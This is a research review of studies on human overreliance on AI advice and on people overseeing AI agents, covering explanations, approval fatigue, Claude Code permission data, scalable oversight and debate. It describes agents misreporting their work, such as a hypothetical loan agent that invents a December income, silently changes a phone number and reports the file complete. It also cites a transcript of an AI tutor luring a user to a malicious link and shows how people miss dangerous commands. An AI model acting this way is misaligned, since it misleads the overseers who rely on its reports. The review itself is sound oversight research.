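An explanation that can be checked helps only if people check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall.

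The highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes. It did on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because solving the maze unaided was a lot of work and following the path was easy. The benefit disappeared when written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the path. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

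These results are encouraging because they suggest that overreliance is partly a response to circumstances that a designer or an employer can change. If the loan officer needs ten minutes to check a score, checking forty a day would take six hours and forty minutes. At one minute each, it would take forty minutes, and she might do it. But the mazes were an unusually easy case for explanations because every mistake was visible, unlike a credit model's mistakes. Making a misleading list of reasons quicker to read would not help the loan officer find those.

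### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose, and psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

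The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation were right only 8 per cent of the time, and people whom the design forced to think were right 27 per cent of the time. Forcing people to think therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost because of the AI's bad advice.

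But across all the meals, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate, at 56 per cent for immediate explanations and 57 for forcing. These averages imply that forcing made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67 per cent compared with 72. In the formula, forcing lowered both p and q. That could be a good trade for a nurse if accepting a wrong dose does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

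People also tended to give worse ratings to the designs that protected them better. People who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more, so the overseers who most need the method may benefit least from it. Asking people for their own answer first is the better supported of these methods, because it also removed the harm in the apartment experiments. However, a bank that introduced it should expect complaints.

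Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. As Fok and Weld describe it, the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one, so the person has to decide. Instead of the 41, the loan officer would see what suggests that the roofer will repay, such as a steady yearly income, and what suggests that he won't, such as a credit card close to its limit.

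This would remove the number she might otherwise defer to. But somebody or something still has to choose the evidence, and if the system has left out the school contract, a balanced list will make the omission hard to notice. The approach would also take her longer. In the closest test among these experiments, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers, and accuracy didn't improve. But that version still included a recommendation, so it wasn't a fair test of Miller's idea.

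### Explanations written by language models

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its answer even when nobody asks, and those reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that nine took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of that process.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults recruited online each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links. The researchers had prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and taken the links from the search engine Perplexity.

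The first two columns of figures in the table are their results. The last two apply the formula to those results, first with Theta's actual accuracy and then with a hypothetical 90 per cent.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers (p) | Accepted wrong answers (q) | Team accuracy, AI right 50% | Team accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
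| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

In the top row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, but Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values in any single row. Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources alone were the only addition that raised p and clearly lowered q.

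The last column complicates the advice to a designer. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, explanations alone would work better than sources alone, because there would be so many right answers to accept. The two would work equally well if the AI were right about 75 per cent of the time. These estimates hold only if people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which they might not. The comparison also shows why a company that measures only overall accuracy, or only satisfaction, may choose a screen on which its users catch fewer mistakes.

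Explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants wrote a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time. With an explanation, they did so only 28 per cent of the time and were more confident in their answers. This is a problem for Weld and Bansal's idea that people can question a system until they are satisfied, because a fluent first answer may satisfy them too soon.

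Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil and then put the country's population at 213 million out of the continent's 430 million, about half. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three of the twelve questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Even so, 70 per cent is high for an error that people could find by comparing two numbers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

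Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate. A chatbot that invents its sources could make people more trusting without giving them anything to check.

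### Putting the evidence on the screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier. They asked 208 people, recruited online from six English-speaking countries, to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Two documents the AI had based its verdict on were one click away on the same screen. Participants had five minutes per claim and could either use the verdict or say that it needed more research. A third saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

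About 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 37 percentage points. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the largest gap was 5 points.

The documents can't be credited with the whole difference. Kim's questions were chosen to be misleading, and asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer. More importantly, every participant in the fact-checking experiment had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

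The experiment does show that the explanations added little once the evidence was available. People used wrong verdicts 32 per cent of the time with the explanation of uncertainty, 39 per cent with the explanation of the verdict and 36 per cent with neither, and these differences weren't significant. Yet people rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than the bare percentage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, treats an explanation's utility as separate from its plausibility and faithfulness. People's ratings don't establish utility either, since here they didn't match what changed people's decisions.

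Some people relied on the explanation instead of checking the documents. Of those given no explanation, 83 per cent opened all of them, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those given one. People who trusted the AI more also relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence, though both links were weak.

People with access to evidence may still judge it badly. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable, so a false document full of figures might have convinced them.

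The loan officer's agent should therefore show the source beside each claim. If the agent reports that the roofer earned $61,000 last year, that line of his tax return should appear next to the figure, so the officer doesn't have to follow a link. This works for a fact in a document but is harder for a conclusion that depends on dozens of earlier steps.

### How people behave when they miss a mistake

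Longer conversations give people more chances to notice an error, but they don't always notice it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted believable errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 participants from two universities as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip.

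People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's reply. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information. An overseer who has doubts would do better to check a source that the chatbot didn't write.

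Liu and colleagues hope that software could spot these patterns and warn only the people who need it, instead of making everyone wait 30 seconds for every answer. But the patterns are correlations, so a warning might needlessly annoy someone who copied a whole section because she had already checked it. The researchers haven't yet shown that such warnings reduce errors.

### Crowdworkers and professionals

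Most of the participants in the studies in this section were members of the public who earned a few dollars for half an hour or less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

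Professionals may catch more mistakes than crowdworkers, because verifying an answer takes knowledge of the task. A loan officer can spot an implausible income for a roofer where a crowdworker can't. She also has more at stake than a crowdworker with 50 cents on the line, and higher stakes reduced overreliance in the maze studies. But she has a queue of cases and a manager who may count how many she finishes, so each check takes time she needs for other cases. After months of mostly good scores, she may also have stopped checking them, and a fifteen-minute experiment can't reproduce that.

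Evidence on professionals from elsewhere in this field is mixed. The European bankers and recruiters who chose between applicants followed their AI so little that most lost money as a result. The data scientists who checked a model with charts were ready to explain away a planted fault. So it would be a mistake to use the crowdworkers' figures for p and q as estimates for a bank's staff, or to assume that professionals avoid the problem.

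The results probably apply better to people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know. A carer who asks about a dose of medicine is in much the same position as somebody who asks Theta about Brazil, except that she has more reason to open the source, which she would still have to understand.

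## Whether people keep control when agents do the work

Someone overseeing an agent has much more to check than someone reviewing a credit score. She often has to check the agent's work after spending half an hour on something else, because she delegated the task to free her time. Researchers studied this kind of supervision in power stations and cockpits long before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

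*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly has to watch the system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

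Automation makes it harder for people both to take over from a system and to monitor it. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to work out what has gone wrong, and people lose both without practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to controlling it. Bainbridge cited research showing that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to it for more than about half an hour.

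In a hypothetical example, the loan officer's agent takes forty steps to process an application and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. About 33 applications in 100 contain a mistake, so she stays alert and catches half of them. The developer then raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent. Now only about 4 applications in 100 contain a mistake, so she gets out of the habit of checking and catches one in twenty of them.

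She has become a much worse overseer, yet fewer than 4 bad applications in 100 get past her, compared with about 17 before. An operator can lose control of a system while its results improve. The bank may accept this until the agent makes an expensive mistake that nobody catches. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators seldom have to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

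Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's point applies to agents. Users have to approve an agent's actions and judge whether they are safe while also trying to do their own work. After enough requests, users stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The paper also describes a problem that Bainbridge's operators didn't have. Developers often train models on people's responses, so a careless approval today could teach a later model that a bad action was acceptable.

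Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence that skills fade comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The experiments on agents are too short to show anyone losing a skill, but they do show how well people notice mistakes.

### What the officer and her agent need to communicate

Before an overseer can correct an agent, she has to know what it is doing, and it has to have the right information about what she wants. Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, call this establishing common ground. Weld is another of the authors, so the paper brings together people who had earlier made different cases for intelligibility. They list twelve challenges, which fall into three groups:

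- What the user needs to convey: her goal, her preferences, and what the agent should do differently next time.
- What the agent needs to convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has achieved the goal.
- Difficulties that affect all of this: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to take into account.

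Suppose the officer asks her agent to get the roofer's file ready for Friday. She wants every figure to have a document behind it, but the agent treats the file as ready once every box is full. The December bank statement is missing, so the agent enters the average of the other eleven months, which is far too high for a roofer in winter. It also replaces his phone number with one from an old invoice, a change she has no reason to look for. Then it reports that the file is complete. If she spots the December figure and tells the agent never to estimate an income, she won't know whether it will follow that instruction for the next applicant.

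The agent could remedy these failures by listing its estimates, the records it changed and the instructions it has stored. But each addition would lengthen the report, and the officer already has several pages to read. Bansal and colleagues based their list on earlier research and their own experience of building agents, so it doesn't show how often each failure happens or how often users notice.

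### Three studies of Magentic-UI

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needs their approval for actions it can't undo. A trace lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

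In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at once. All were familiar with agents, though none had used this one. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Wrong results | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket gained only two |
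| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

Overall, 16 of 31 results were wrong. The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

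The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked phrases to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited summary and 65 per cent with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price, which would account for the flowchart's poor result.

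For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the evidence. Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, judged four finished answers with this display and four with a copy of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

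The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary, and then reduced slightly because small samples exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the standard display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was just under 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which the correction reduces to 0.65. It is written as −0.65 because the time went down.

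| | Standard display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only twelve people, the intervals are very wide. The first two include zero, so there may be no real effect on speed or accuracy, and the third only just excludes zero.

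On the published averages, participants got 35 of 48 judgements right with the standard display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The breakdown by type of answer implies that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra right judgements came from accepting correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. So the new display didn't help people catch more mistakes, and it made them more confident about the 11 they missed.

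The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so it ticked requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met. A product that built its checklist from an agent's reports would have the same fault. The experiment may also understate what a better display can do, because participants could open a browser and redo the task themselves, which few people would bother doing at work.

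Some researchers want software to search the trace instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for programs that search an agent's work for important choices it never showed the user, such as the assumption about where the family lived. The program must also point to the evidence so the user can check it. That could save the officer a lot of reading, but she would depend on a second system to identify the important choices.

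### Silent defects and visible failures

Nothing on the screen indicated the pizza and aquarium errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Their co-author Pattie Maes argued for delegating to agents in the 1997 debates with Shneiderman.

They began by interviewing twelve regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

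In the main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with the help of a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment exposed the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

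Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). They readily identified the visible failures, although the study doesn't report a comparable rate for these, and they couldn't finish a task until the checks passed. In 79 per cent of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot may not be enough to make people good overseers.

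In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required test to check the code, but often their checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't show this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero and the program would give $50. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

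Participants did two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds they saw how their first solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but when they did, they recognised the defect more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. If feedback explains the rest, the loan officer, who seldom gets feedback, would be less likely to improve in this way.

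Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, people overseeing an agent that usually succeeds will be inattentive most of the time, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

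### What developers do at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, drew up a plan with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Many of them broke large jobs into small pieces so that each result would be easier to check. This was sensible, but it becomes harder to keep up as agents take on longer jobs.

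Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in how developers reviewed the results:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The other evidence casts doubt on the first two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents dropped about 28 per cent of their planned steps, and every silent defect in the Python experiment had passed its tests. Still, some shortcuts are unavoidable, because a developer who reviewed everything would lose most of the time the agent had saved. The developers also adjusted how closely they checked the work according to the stakes. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked,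 while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

Some experimental evidence supports the effort they put into planning. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, with 48 participants using live websites. The strategies based on a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't improve people's ability to stop such actions, once visible, by as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement. A good plan may therefore prevent mistakes, but the person who approved it still has to notice any that remain.

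### Approving less and interrupting more

The best data on everyday use come from a company that sells an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

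Anthropic leans towards the interpretation that experienced users direct their oversight better, by letting routine actions through and stepping in when something goes wrong. The other interpretation is that people's oversight lapses as they come to trust the agent.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show whether people keep control, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, without interrupting. Suppose 20 turns in every 100 go wrong, and each refusal or interruption stops one of them. A new user stops 13 by refusing 8 bad actions when the agent asks and interrupting 5 times. An experienced user, who has turned off the requests, stops 9 by interrupting. He interrupts almost twice as often but catches fewer mistakes. If the new user had refused only 2 bad actions, she would have stopped 7, and his approach would be the better one. Which approach is better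 therefore depends partly on how reliably people refuse bad actions when the agent asks for permission.

People seem to be very poor at reviewing agents' permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. A careful person would do the same if 97 per cent were safe, but the company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, as approval fatigue would predict. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but that is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

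People who turn off these requests therefore give up little protection, which counts against the view that they have abandoned effective oversight. But this doesn't show that they interrupt at the right times. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many mistakes users let pass without interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

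Another of its figures fits the less flattering reading. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. This needn't be carelessness, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But it means people are least involved in the tasks where a mistake is probably hardest to spot.

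Users are much more critical of plans than of permission requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns something they care about, whereas a permission request interrupts them for approval of one command among hundreds. The officer would probably use her attention better by approving one plan and one final letter than by approving forty steps.

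In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default on most of its plans. The check replaces permission requests, approving safe actions and blocking risky ones. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that it had dealt with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The automated check does this job better than a tired person, but it improves safety by taking a decision away from the user.

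### How much control is left

Shneiderman argues that high automation and high human control are compatible, and Magentic-UI comes close to what he asks for. The agent does complicated work, and its user can change the plan, take over or refuse an action. Yet about half of the results in the first study were wrong, and being able to intervene is of little use to users who don't know that anything has gone wrong.

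Shneiderman could reply that the display was badly designed, since his principles require informative feedback. That would be a fair criticism of the standard trace, which participants found long and repetitive. But the redesigned display gave much clearer feedback, and people caught no more errors with it. One study of twelve people can't rule out that a better design would help, but those who expect the interface to solve the problem now need to show that it can.

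His claim holds up better for kinds of control that don't require anyone to be vigilant. The officer can decide what the agent should do and which records it may open. An interlock on its emails works whether or not she is paying attention. Reversible actions help too, because she can repair a mistake she finds a week later. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions by agents built on its models are irreversible, but its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is a large part of what the bank wants its agent to do.

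Employers can also help overseers stay vigilant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest building in deliberate pauses, rotating the people who oversee agents, and adopting procedures that preserve their skills. The bank could have the officer process a few applications a month without the agent. It could also plant known errors in the agent's work and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. She would then have a reason to keep looking, and the bank would learn how many errors she catches. None of these studies tested planting errors in agents' work, but the improvement between rounds in the Python experiment makes it worth trying.

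Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with technical skills, such as programmers and employees of technology firms. Office workers may do worse because they know less about how an agent can fail, and are less likely to suspect, for example, that it read only the top half of a web page. But some may know more about the material they check, whereas the technology workers were checking aquarium prices and recipes, on which they had no special knowledge. If a roofer's December income were recorded as the same as his average for the rest of the year, a loan officer would have a good chance of noticing the error, though a temporary clerk probably wouldn't.

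## Whether people can judge work beyond their own expertise

A clearer report may not help people judge work outside their expertise, because they can understand an explanation without knowing whether it is true. For example, a temporary clerk checking an AI agent's report on a roofer's finances can read it as well as anyone and still miss that the December income is inflated.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language, correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's answer went through the sentence piece by piece and explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Anyone can follow that explanation, but it would be just as easy to follow with the two definitions swapped, and a reader who knows no Lojban would have no reason to object.

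The loan officer would be in this position if her agent read the roofer's contract and reported that the school could cancel without paying, because she knows lending but not contract law. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

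### Non-experts with an unreliable chatbot

Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers pick a task on which the AI is better than the participants but worse than experts, and measure how close the participants can get to expert answers with the AI's help. The tasks in this study were 100 hard exam questions and 100 questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each story question. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

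| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants cross-examined the model. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers were consistent. The results come from only eight people, though, because the researchers excluded the best performer in each group of five, who had done better without help than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which overseers rarely do.

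Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30 answers out of 100 and the model is right about two-thirds of the other 70. She scores about 77 without evaluating any of the model's answers. This strategy no longer improves on the model's own score once the model can correctly answer every question she can. It also doesn't explain the results on the stories.

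For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. In one, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model that had originally answered three of them correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 by accepting all the model's original answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options, which didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall but did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

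The other experiment gave people far more time. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, earned at least $17.50 per question, and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also had an AI-written list of points to look up. Those with the list got 73 per cent right and those without it got 74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. People can use a source to verify an answer only if they can recognise what the source proves.

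### Breaking the task into parts

One remedy is to divide a hard question into easier ones. The loan officer may be unable to say whether the school can cancel, but she can check whether the contract has a clause 9, read it and see whether both sides signed. Somebody, usually the AI, has to split the question, and nobody checks a part that the split leaves out. Somebody also has to combine the answers. If a conclusion depends on nine parts and each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, all nine are right only about 63 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

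Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared this method with showing people the AI's answers. They collected 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the ability to spot deception by AI assistants, and about 420 lay people answered them unaided. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 69 per cent of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 50 per cent of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 9 per cent of questions. Using confidence ratings to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

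The researchers then used 122 of the test questions on which the AI had least confidence, where human help should matter most. One group of participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them, and participants helped with the roughly one-fifth it was unsure about. The AI then combined the results into a final answer.

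| Accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points (confidence interval 6 to 29) when the AI was right and by 5.3 points (−2 to 13) when it was wrong. The second gain could easily be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. So the method mostly helped people agree with a correct AI. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference between the gains may be smaller than it looks.

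Delegating subtasks showed no such asymmetry, but only because it didn't help in either case. Neither change (−7.7 and +1.2 points) was significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because they worked on subtasks without seeing its answers. But they also describe a screen that displayed the AI's proposed answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that delegation protects people from overreliance.

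Results varied a lot with the kind of question, though the samples were very small. Delegation helped most on questions about long stories, where the majority answer was right on 10 out of 16, compared with 6 for people alone. It helped a little on questions that combined separate facts people could look up. Delegation did worse than people alone on graduate-level science, where the majority answer was right on 1 question out of 12, compared with 6, and on transcripts that might show an AI deceiving someone, where it was right on none of 17, compared with 9.

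The failures to detect deception are the most instructive. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatting about gardening tried to get its user to click a malicious link. The AI that divided up the task produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. All ten could have been answered perfectly without anyone noticing the deception. The bank's agent might likewise split the roofer's file into forty sensible checks, none of them on whether the contract was genuine.

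On those transcripts, lay people working alone tended to catch an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, whereas the AI tended to catch suspicious links. A company could send each case to whichever is better at that kind, but someone would first have to identify the kind.

Some tasks span several fields, so no single expert can pick the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy on such tasks using experts who can only rule options out. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI answers wrongly, there is a one in three chance that the expert ruled out its answer. So if experts rule out the AI's answer on 5 per cent of questions, the AI is wrong on about 15 per cent. A hospital could use this estimate to decide whether to buy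 a diagnostic tool, but a nurse couldn't use it to work out which of the tool's answers to reject.

### Debate and criticism

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who can follow the dispute doesn't need to know the subject.

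In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges couldn't, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent with no help. They scored 78 per cent after questioning a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

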